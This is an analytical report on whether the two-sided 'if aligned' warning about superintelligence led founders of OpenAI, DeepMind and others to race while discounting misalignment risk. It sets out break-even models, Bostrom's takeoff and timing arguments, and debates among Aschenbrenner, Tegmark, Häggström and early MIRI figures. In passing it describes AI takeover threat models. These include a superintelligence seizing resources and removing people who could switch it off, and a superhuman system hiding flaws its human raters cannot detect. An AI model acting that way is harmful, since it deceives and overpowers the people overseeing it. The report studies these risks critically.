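# Does "if aligned" lead builders of superintelligence to discount the danger?

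## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers call it "aligned" if it pursues what its makers or humanity intend. People who warn about superintelligence often say that if it is aligned, those people will gain almost everything, including vast wealth, cures for diseases and perhaps control of the future, and that if it isn't, everyone will die. The words "if aligned" may help explain why people who feared superintelligence set out to build it. On this account, ambitious readers were drawn to the benefits, treated alignment as one of the problems they would solve along the way, and hurried to build it.

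An email of 25 May 2015 shows the kind of response in question. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would then be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the record of Musk's later lawsuit. Altman suggested nonprofit ownership and promised to support regulation, but wrote nothing about how anyone would make the finished system safe. By the end of that year the two had co-founded OpenAI. The email is consistent with Altman having dismissed the danger, but also with his having taken it seriously and trusted Google least of all with it.

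*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a book review in The Argument, gives a close version of the claim. According to the review, many companies are trying to build a superintelligence that they think could kill everyone, "out of optimism that along the way they can make it not want to". The book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

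### What the terms mean

Founders write more often about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about superintelligence. TIME describes AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. A superintelligence would far surpass humans at those tasks. Many writers don't distinguish between the two because they expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI.

The best-known argument for a short step comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

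dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. At first all the effort comes from people. Once the AI is good enough at AI research, its work adds to O, and each gain speeds up the next. In one illustration, human effort alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months, with recalcitrance falling as ability rises. Once the AI contributes as much as everyone else combined, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and a thousandfold increase takes less than 18 months. Bostrom presents this as one of many possible curves, and other assumptions about R give much slower growth.

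The speed of the takeoff matters because it determines how much advantage a small lead gives. Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [a project] to achieve complete world domination". Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine months before the AI's own work drives most of the progress and three months after. A project with a six-month head start then finishes three months before its nearest rival reaches the fast phase. Bostrom compares this with six twentieth-century races for technologies such as the atomic bomb and the satellite, in which the runner-up trailed by between about one month and five years, so a six-month lead would be ordinary. If the takeoff lasted decades, no project would get far enough ahead to dominate.

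That dependence on speed drew objections early. In Katja Grace's online reading group on this chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take over. The objection applies to the prize as well as the danger, because a slow transition with many competitors might still make AI companies very rich but would not give one of them control of the world.

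Alignment is the loosest of these terms. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay from December 2025, O'Sullivan describes it as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. Altman, in a June 2025 essay quoted by The Argument, describes it as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act toward "what we collectively really want over the long-term". An AI that faithfully obeyed one company's board might meet O'Sullivan's definition but fall far short of Altman's. This report uses "alignment" for both meanings and notes where the difference matters.

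### Why the prize and the catastrophe come together

Both halves of the warning assume that great intelligence brings great power. Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. How an AI uses its power depends on its goals, and Bostrom argues that intelligence puts almost no limit on what those goals may be. For example, a brilliant AI could have the sole goal of calculating the digits of pi.

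Bostrom argues that even an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would be dangerous, because nearly any goal gives its holder reason to gather resources and remove threats. More computers would let the AI calculate more digits. People might switch it off, and their bodies and farmland are made of matter it could use. If it also had a decisive strategic advantage, human extinction would follow as a side effect.

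An aligned superintelligence could be just as powerful as one that takes people apart for their atoms. Bostrom writes that if the transition goes well, a superintelligence could almost certainly extend the lives of people then living indefinitely and restore their youth. The available resources would also be vast, since the observable universe, if otherwise uninhabited, holds more than one vacant galaxy for every person alive. A writer who argues that misalignment would be fatal therefore has to convince readers that the machine would be immensely powerful, and in doing so describes something many of them will want.

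This report calls the two-sided statement *the conditional* and its "if aligned" part *the condition*. Bostrom calls existential catastrophe a plausible *default* outcome, the one to expect "absent a special effort", because a goal like calculating pi is technically far easier to build in than human welfare. The conditional hides this imbalance because joining two outcomes with an "if" can make them sound equally likely. The bad outcome may also require less power. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, so an AI could destroy the world without ever being able to control it. Someone who hopes to control the future needs a machine that is both powerful enough to dominate and aligned.

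### Who is supposed to win

Bostrom begins his chapter on decisive strategic advantage with projects run by people. He asks how far ahead a frontrunner might get, how large the winning project would be, and whether the winner would use its lead to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. His main historical comparison is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs and did not use them to take over the world.

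The AI itself becomes the possible holder of the advantage only at the end of the chapter. Bostrom lists what tends to keep people from seizing total power. Most people would not stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it. Conspirators have to fear one another, revolutions rarely turn out as planned, and conquest takes lives and money. An AI need not share these restraints. By the chapter on doom, the superintelligence has the advantage, and humanity's future depends on its goals.

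Read in full, the book makes it clear enough that the makers of a misaligned system gain nothing and die with everyone else. Summaries easily lose this point. Quillette (2024), looking back at the book after ten years, gives the advantage to the first team to reach superintelligence and concludes that OpenAI will rule the world if it stays in front. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* gives the advantage to a country and asks whether it will be America or China. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and avert the existential risks "that remain for any winner". But if the system is misaligned, no human wins, so naming a team or a nation as the winner already assumes that the system is aligned.

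These are commentators, so their phrasing cannot show how founders thought, but it does show that the condition can drop out without anybody arguing against it. Musk used the same grammar in 2016 when he wrote of Google's AI company DeepMind that "if they win, it will be really bad news", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. By "they" he meant people, and his fear in that email was of an AI that obeyed the wrong ones. The two-sided warning leaves out this third outcome. Someone who fears it most has a reason to build first that involves no optimism about alignment.

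### The claim in five premises

"The wording of the warning made builders race" sounds like one assertion, but it needs all of these to be true:

1. Influential warnings about superintelligence had the two-sided form.
2. The people who went on to build advanced AI read or heard those warnings.
3. Those people discounted the condition, meaning that they acted on a higher chance of alignment than their own evidence supported.
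4. The wording caused the discounting, and not rivalry, money or the temperament they already had.
5. The discounting made them start a race or speed one up, where a race means that developers move faster and spend less on safety for fear that a rival will finish first.

Anyone can check Premise 1 using only texts and dates. The warnings are in print, so readers can see whether they present the prize and the catastrophe together, and whether they appeared before the decisions they supposedly influenced.

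Premise 2 needs a record of who read what and when, and some of that record is easy to find. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian 2015) reports that Musk promoted Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter, that Bill Gates recommended it, and that Silicon Valley's elite treated Bostrom as a sage. The book's acknowledgements thank Musk, Yudkowsky, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg for extensive discussions. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and leads it within Google. Legg, another co-founder, was its chief scientist from the start and used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted. The list does not include Altman, Ilya Sutskever (the machine-learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and Musk) or Dario Amodei (who worked at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic, which he leads). Being thanked shows that someone talked with Bostrom, but not that they agreed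 with him, and being left off the list shows very little. The dates matter more, because DeepMind is four years older than *Superintelligence*, so any warning that moved its founders to start it must have come before the book. The Argument points to the circle around Yudkowsky in the early 2000s.

Premise 3 is much harder to test because it concerns the gap between what people believed and what they had grounds to believe. Suppose the evidence in 2015 supported a one-in-three chance of alignment. A founder who planned as if the chance were nine in ten discounted the "if aligned" condition, but a founder who accepted one in three and built anyway, because a rival's chance looked like one in ten, did not. Their companies might look identical from outside. Telling them apart requires private estimates from the time, or conduct that only one of the two beliefs would explain, such as a refusal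 to plan for failed alignment.

Bostrom described something like this response in *Superintelligence*, before most of these companies existed. The book opens with a fable in which sparrows decide to raise an owl as a helper. One of them asks whether they should first learn to tame owls. The elder replies that taming sounds exceedingly difficult, and so does finding an egg, so they should start with the egg. The elder acknowledges that taming is difficult but postpones it. Whether that counts as discounting the danger depends on whether one reads "if aligned" as a statement of uncertainty, a task, or a requirement to meet before anyone builds.

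Testing premise 4 calls for comparisons with builders who never met the two-sided warning, readers who met it and stayed out of AI, and people who heard the same danger described in other words. Without such comparisons, founders' own explanations are about the best evidence available, and they often point to other causes. Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. In the same testimony, Fortune (2026) reports, Musk described AI's future as either a "Terminator" outcome or a Gene Roddenberry one, after the creator of *Star Trek*. So Musk had the two-sided picture and still named a quarrel with a rival as the cause. A litigant's memory of events ten years earlier deserves some suspicion, but it is direct testimony, and it counts against premise 4. O'Sullivan thinks profit explains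 all of it. The Argument describes the builders' optimism, then adds that some think superintelligence is inevitable and want to be the ones who make it, and that some would welcome AIs replacing humanity.

Premise 5 holds only if an overconfident founder would have started later, gone slower or spent more on safety with a sounder estimate. Showing that the founder was overconfident and that a race followed doesn't establish this, because a founder who believed that Google would press on regardless might have done none of those things.

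Premises 1 and 2 can both be true even if the other three are false. The warnings could have been two-sided, and every founder could have read them closely, but the founders could have raced only because they feared one another. This is easy to overlook because there is plenty of quotable evidence for 1 and 2 and little evidence for the rest. If the first two are certain, and 3, 4 and 5 each have an even chance of being true given that the ones before it hold, the whole claim has a one in eight chance of being true.

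## Three ways to read "if aligned", and what it means to discount it

"If it's aligned, we gain everything" can express an uncertainty, describe a task or set a requirement. The same is true of "If the bridge holds, we'll reach the village by noon." A hiker who says this may be guessing about a bridge that nobody can inspect, an engineer may be planning to reinforce the bridge that morning, and a guide may be refusing to let anyone cross before an inspection.

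Read as an uncertainty, "if aligned" means that a superintelligence may or may not turn out aligned, and a would-be builder has to weigh the odds against the stakes. Read as a task, it means that alignment is work the builder will do, so the sensible response is to hire researchers, give them computers and keep building. Read as a requirement, it means that nobody may build a superintelligence until someone has shown that it will be aligned, however long that takes.

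OpenAI treated alignment as a task with a deadline. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new "Superalignment" team, which was to solve the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence within four years. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence instead makes safety a requirement by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

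The task reading can also lead people to neglect other preparations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) responds to a sceptic who argues that an aligned superintelligence could solve all our other problems, so alignment is the only one anyone needs to work on now. The sceptic takes the danger of misalignment seriously, but treats the expected benefits of aligned superintelligence as a reason to put off all other work.

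So the same sentence can support a wager, a hiring plan or a ban. If someone who means a ban warns a founder who hears a hiring plan, both may leave believing they agree. Something like this happens in Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl, when one sparrow proposes taming the owl as a requirement and the elder accepts it as a task for later.

### When building pays

Someone who treats alignment as an uncertainty needs to know how likely it must be before building is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the system is aligned, *V* the value of the prize and *L* the size of the loss if the system is misaligned. Suppose that a builder who abstains gains and loses nothing. The expected value of building is then

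pV − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if

p > L / (V + L)

Suppose the prize is worth 100 units to the builder and the catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000. The threshold for going ahead is then 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. A builder with a 0.95 chance of success expects 95 − 50 = +45 and should go ahead. At 0.85, the expected value is 85 − 150 = −65, and the builder should stay out. Each percentage point of *p* changes the expected value by 11 units, so a builder who overestimates a 0.85 chance by ten points would go ahead by mistake.

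Checking against expert opinion would not reveal an error of that size. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If misalignment were the only way that catastrophe could happen, those researchers would put *p* at no more than 0.90, which is just under the threshold, and most of the others would put it above. The paper assumes a 15% risk, which gives the losing bet of −65. A founder could accept all these figures and still think that one careful company had better odds than the field as a whole.

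The threshold depends on how the prize compares with the loss, so a bigger prize can justify building even if *p* stays the same. If the builder values the prize at 200 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.83, and a 0.85 chance now gives +20. So a founder who talks constantly about curing diseases isn't necessarily making a mistake. The mistake would be to treat the size of the prize as a reason to believe the odds are better.

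The loss, *L*, depends on whose lives the builder cares about. *L* is enormous and the threshold is close to 1 for someone who cares about every future generation, but someone who cares only about staying alive stands to lose one life, which old age will end anyway. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 analysis, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

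The formula also assumes that abstaining has no downside, which is false if a careless rival would build superintelligence anyway. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the people most worried about such a rival have the strongest incentive to race.

### Why "solvable" isn't enough

Founders and researchers often express confidence that alignment is solvable. That is a claim about only part of *p*. For deliberate work to produce an aligned superintelligence, a solution has to exist, someone has to find it before the system is finished, and the people who finish the system have to use it. Suppose the chance that a solution exists is 0.9. If one exists, the chance of finding it in time is 0.6, and if someone finds it, the chance that the builders use it is 0.7. Then

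0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38

With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, a 0.38 chance of success gives an expected value of about −580. A builder who mistook the 0.9 for *p* would calculate −10 and think the bet was nearly fair. For *p* to reach the break-even threshold of 0.91 as the product of three equal factors, each factor would have to be about 0.97.

The product can be too low, because a system might turn out aligned by luck, without anyone finding a general solution. If there were a one-in-five chance of that whenever deliberate work failed, *p* would rise from 0.38 to about 0.50. The product can also be too high, because even the 0.9 is open to dispute. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful and humanity survives because it has aligned the AI. They doubt that the story is viable, partly because they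 expect AIs to form goals that conflict with ours.

Finding a solution in time and then using it both depend on institutions, which can change quickly. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the computer scientist Aaronson described the Superalignment team as "now-disbanded" when he introduced a former member's work. The team's four-year program had lasted less than one year. This ended one of the better-funded attempts to solve the problem in time, though the problem was no less solvable than before.

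### Four builders

Overestimating the chance of alignment counts as discounting the condition only if the appeal of the prize caused the overestimate. Four imaginary builders show what counts. Each goes ahead, and the stakes are again 100 and 1,000 unless a builder sees them differently.

The hopeful builder has evidence that supports a 0.85 chance of alignment but, after months of imagining the diseases a superintelligence could cure, plans on 0.95. Using the higher number discounts the danger and makes a bet worth −65 look worth +45.

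The dissenter also plans on 0.95, but because they read the experiments differently, perhaps because today's systems usually learn what their trainers meant. The dissenter may be badly wrong, with consequences just as bad as if the hopeful builder were wrong. But this is an ordinary disagreement about evidence, and the prize did not influence the dissenter's estimate.

The gambler accepts 0.85 and builds anyway. Perhaps this builder values the prize at 200, or likes long shots. One can fairly call that reckless, especially since it also risks everyone else's life, but the gambler's estimate is honest.

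The denier thinks AI poses no such danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former Superalignment researcher whom Aaronson was introducing, describes such people in Situational Awareness' *V. Parting Thoughts*. He writes that "effective accelerationists", who want AI to progress as fast as possible, deny the risks by denying AGI itself and expect little more than clever chatbots. A builder who expects only chatbots has no reason to believe in the prize either, so the two-sided warning can hardly have tempted them.

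Only the hopeful builder discounts the condition. This builder is hard to tell from the dissenter, since both will say 0.95 if asked. One sign of discounting would be an estimate that rises when the conversation turns to the benefits, because the chance of alignment doesn't depend on how much anyone wants it. Another would be an estimate that rises after good news but doesn't fall after bad news. Either pattern might show up in letters and plans written over several years, but it can't show up in a single confident statement.

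### Aschenbrenner's race and Tegmark's reply

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, is a good test of the definition because it describes the danger at length and still urges a race. Its chapter on alignment, *IIIc. Superalignment*, calls controlling AI much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable technical problem.

He explains the problem through the method developers then used to steer their models, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like. This works while people can judge the answers. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, the raters couldn't tell whether it had hidden a security hole in the code, so training would have nothing useful to reinforce.

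Aschenbrenner's plan has two stages. First, researchers align systems that are somewhat smarter than people. They might use AI assistants to point out suspicious lines of code, look inside the model for signs of lying, or rely on good behavior on easy problems carrying over to hard ones. Aschenbrenner had worked on that last idea at OpenAI, where his team had small models supervise larger ones and found that this closed some, but not all, of the gap between them. In the second stage, millions of copies of these aligned systems work out how to align their far more powerful successors.

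He is "incredibly bullish" that a solution exists, but more divided on whether it will be found in time. He gives the first stage a reasonable chance of mostly working, but the second frightens him because systems might go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. He is gloomy about whether companies would use a solution, since he thinks no lab has shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. He concludes that "we're counting way too much on luck", and admits in a footnote that muddling through is in some sense a terrible plan.

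It's hard to get from those judgments to 0.91. Aschenbrenner favors racing anyway, mostly because of the other terms in the calculation. He thinks misalignment is probably not the biggest risk from AI, and he fears a permanent dictatorship if China gets there first, so he thinks abstaining would be very bad. He also expects a lead to make alignment more likely. Elsewhere in Situational Awareness, he argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months at the critical moment to make sure its systems were safe, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin. He dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

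On this evidence, Aschenbrenner looks more like a dissenter, or a gambler who rates the harm of losing to China unusually high, than like the hopeful builder. One passage in the closing essay does fit the hopeful builder. He calls the dangers "manageable" provided that serious people take charge, even though he explained in the alignment chapter that the security and chain of command he considers necessary are not on track. Either hope or fear of China could explain why he still calls the dangers manageable.

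Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has led a research group on AI safety since 2017, attributes the gap to hope. His October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, is mainly a reply to Dario Amodei, who had proposed an "entente" strategy in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by moving quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. Tegmark calls the strategy a delusion and names Aschenbrenner as another supporter of it.

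Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race". He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but here both sides lose if either one finishes, because AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but they predict that they themselves will keep control. Tegmark challenges them to publish a plan for doing so. He doesn't accept that a company might be keeping a good plan secret, because any company that might lose the race would rather share the plan with its rivals than have them build a machine they can't control.

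Tegmark treats alignment as a requirement. He would let companies build any AI tool that people can control, but would hold back AGI until its makers offer a numerical guarantee of safety, as regulators already demand for jet engines and nuclear reactors. For reactors, he cites a requirement that the risk of a meltdown be below 0.0001% a year. If the risk from AGI had to be below one in a million in total, rather than per year, *p* would have to exceed 0.999999. In the break-even formula, that means treating the catastrophe as about a million times as bad as the prize is good.

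Aschenbrenner and Tegmark disagree most sharply about what a lead would do. Aschenbrenner expects it to give more time for safety, while Tegmark expects an American sprint to provoke a Chinese one, after which both sides cut corners. Who is right depends on how governments behave, and neither essay settles that.

"Delusion" and "hopium" are claims about why people believe something, and Tegmark has weaker evidence for those claims. He shows that research on control was far behind research on capability, which is a reason to think his opponents wrong, but he explicitly sets aside whether self-interest drives their argument. In a later post, he described a camp within the AI safety community that wants to race to superintelligence "safely", and reported that its members typically argue that superintelligence is coming anyway, so their own group had better build it. Someone could reason that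 way even with a very low estimate of *p*.

### Accepting the risk at full weight

In 2014 Bostrom did more than almost anyone to spread the warning. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated when launching a superintelligence would be best for people now alive, and found that even a very high risk of extinction is often worth accepting. He compares the choice to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical change everyone else now alive will die within decades.

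His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With an aligned one, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

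which means any risk below about 97%. In the terms of the break-even formula, the prize is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so *p* needs to be only about 0.03. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting has a price, because people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

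t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today (so it measures danger, unlike the *p* used above) and r is the rate at which research shrinks that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Starting from a 50% risk, the formula gives these results:

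| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The strangest result is in the first row, where safety research barely advances and the model's best option is to launch at once despite a 50% risk. Waiting a year would lower that risk by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of people would die of other causes.

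When Bostrom adds complications, the best delay gets longer if people care less about years in the distant future, or if they value the 1,000th year of life less than the 50th. It gets shorter if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest once they can test the finished system, so the best course is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it.

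Someone who thought alignment had only a one-in-ten chance could accept the simple model and launch without discounting the condition or inflating any estimate. The model allows this because Bostrom sets the loss at 40 years for each living person and nothing for the generations who would never be born. With the same prize, the loss would have to be 13,600 years for each living person, or 340 times what he counts, to bring the threshold back up to 0.91.

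Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only the interests of existing people, that nobody has full control over timing, and that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He writes that it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then reply to critics that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström also objects that the model counts years of good life and ignores most of what people want. Bostrom does consider that people care about their families, but he thinks the effects roughly cancel, since concern for children favors waiting and concern for aging parents favors speed. That covers only the living,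 though, and many people, including Häggström, also care about those who will come later. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses to risk surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, whether or not they agree. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a permanent ban. This seems to me his strongest objection, because it would hold even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right.

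Häggström disputes what Bostrom counts and who should decide, but not his estimates of the danger. His worry about discounting is that the paper will encourage Amodei, who he thinks is intelligent enough to see its flaws but also highly motivated to press ahead. There is no evidence that it has. However, Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism, took the paper as support for acceleration, praised Bostrom for endorsing it, and added that the greatest existential risk is slowing down.

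## What the warnings advised and how their authors say they were read

In the 2000s, some of the people warning about superintelligence planned to build a safe one before anyone else could build a dangerous one. Founders who decided to do the same may not have misread the warnings.

### "Someone has to do it"

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for superintelligence. On 1 January 2000, when he was 20, he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which sketched a path to the "Singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and starts to redesign itself. He wrote that he intended to spend his life bringing it about. The first email on his mailing list, SL4, went out the following month, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The philosopher Émile Torres notes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that the list's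 declared topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2024) says its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

Anyone who believes that a clever enough machine would be good anyway does not need the condition "if aligned". Yudkowsky gave up that assumption within about three years. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that would make an AI benevolent, or "friendly", his early word for aligned. By about 2003 the institute had made alignment its main subject.

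Yudkowsky still meant to build a friendly AI. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (2025) transcribed part of a video, first put online in 2011, in which Yudkowsky says his job is to figure out how to build one and then to "go and actually build one". He says the institute's core reasoning was "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us", though it also wanted more people to pay attention to the problem.

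Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who joined the field later, understood the sales pitch to be that the plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. The reasoning was that if somebody is bound to build a superintelligence eventually, a small group that understands the danger should build it before a large group that doesn't. Altman made much the same argument in his May 2015 email to Musk, with Google as the group to beat.

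The two plans differ in the order of the work. Yudkowsky proposed to work out how to make the machine friendly before building it. Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circle, argued around 2011 that one of the main reasons to have a small team was that it could "actually stop and abandon a line of research" if it couldn't show that the result would be safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks this is roughly what happened at MIRI. In his account, MIRI spent some years on confidential research, possibly in an attempt to build an aligned AI, concluded that it wouldn't work, and changed course. A small nonprofit with no product or shareholders can also stop much more easily than a company can. The early plan therefore made alignment both a task for its authors and a condition for building anything, but a reader could easily take away only the task.

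People who knew the institute disagree about how seriously anyone held this plan. Habryka, who has spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, doubts that it was their main strategy during that time. Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute, told the journalist Cade Metz in October 2025 that everybody's goal had always been to communicate the danger. Davis (2025), who was there and published the transcript, notes that Vassar pointed to a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as he said it. The video is better evidence for the earlier years, because in it Yudkowsky describes the job he held at the time. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, an old forum post, also mentions the institute's "plan to form a team to build FAI", or friendly AI, as something its readers already knew about. By 2013 the ambition had shrunk. A commenter on *Relitigating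 the race to build friendly AI* quotes the institute's new bylaws, which list building a superintelligence last among its purposes, and only "as necessary".

Yudkowsky sounded less sure of himself in his writing for academics. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he argued that the greatest danger of AI was that people would think too early that they understood it. He also considered whether it would be better to make people more intelligent first. He did "not assign strong confidence" to the claim that friendly AI was easier or safer than doing so, and wrote that he might switch jobs if a better route turned up. A would-be founder could find good reasons in the chapter to distrust any particular design, but little reason to think that careful people should leave AI alone.

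Bostrom reached many more readers with *Superintelligence* in 2014. In the closing chapters he argues for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which for AI means getting research on control ahead of research on capability. He doesn't advise readers to start AI companies or to ban them. He warns that rival teams would skimp on safety to finish first, and proposes that anyone who develops superintelligence should do it only for the benefit of all humanity. But he would also prefer superintelligence to arrive before certain other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because it could protect people from them. Near the end he compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. The sensible thing would be to put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a trigger in reach, and one of them is bound to press it. A reader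 who accepts this picture won't expect a ban to hold, and may conclude that the most careful developers should be the ones to build superintelligence.

### Objections from inside the circle

Wei Dai, who says he was arguing against the institute's plan as early as 2004, thinks it would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because a small team working quickly and in secret can't check its own work well enough. Dai compares this to cryptography, where researchers publish proofs that a system is secure and their colleagues have every incentive to find a flaw. Some of those systems still turned out years later to be insecure because the proof had relied on a mistaken assumption about what an attacker could do. A superintelligence built in secret would have needed a much harder proof, with far fewer people to review it.

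Dai also calls Yudkowsky clearly overconfident. He considers it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas for a friendly AI were far from working, because he thinks that if they had almost worked, the institute itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world. This comes close to accusing the warning's best-known author of giving too little weight to the condition he had set himself. Dai doesn't blame the prize for this overconfidence, though, and says that overconfidence is hard for anyone to avoid. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had been quite tentative in print, and that a person can work on only one or two plans at a time, however unsure they are.

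In 2022 Katja Grace, who had led the reading group on Bostrom's book, described how some people worried about AI had responded to the danger. In her telling, they announce that AI might kill everyone and that they should therefore design a perfectly good, godlike AI to prevent it. They work on this for fifteen years and then give up because it is too hard. When others ask whether it might be better to stop anyone from building the dangerous machine, they answer that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they may be arrogant but they aren't delusional. Grace objects that her colleagues met enormous technical problems with enthusiasm but dismissed political ones that may not have been any harder.

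Her dialogue is a caricature, and she says that other people in a large community will have had different experiences. Dai, for example, suggested around 2011 trying to delay all significant AI work until a generation of geniuses, produced by cloning or embryo selection, was old enough to do the research. A researcher named Justin Shovelain circulated a similar proposal and reported that most of its roughly two dozen readers agreed with it. Dai doesn't know what became of it. He suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about directly building friendly AI contributed to its disappearance, but says he has no direct evidence.

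Even some people who now support a ban still partly accept the old reasoning. One commenter in the same discussion, who had signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, wrote that no one should build AGI, but that if somebody will build it anyway, it might be right to get there first with a system that is actually aligned.

Yudkowsky had already presented alignment as a task for a small, gifted team, so founders didn't have to turn a requirement into a task themselves. But they departed from his advice by starting to build before they knew how to make the result safe.

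### Money, introductions and interest

Several people have said that the warnings helped to start the race to build AGI. Most mean that the warnings got people interested in AGI, or that those who gave the warnings supplied money and introductions. Either can happen without anyone misjudging the odds of alignment.

The money is the easiest part to document. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, according to a 2025 New York Times profile reprinted in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*. Torres adds that Hassabis and Legg both spoke that year at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference Yudkowsky had founded with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Afterwards Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion and asked for support, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. The next year Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom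 Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded of the danger, invested in DeepMind. A decade later he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for research on AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

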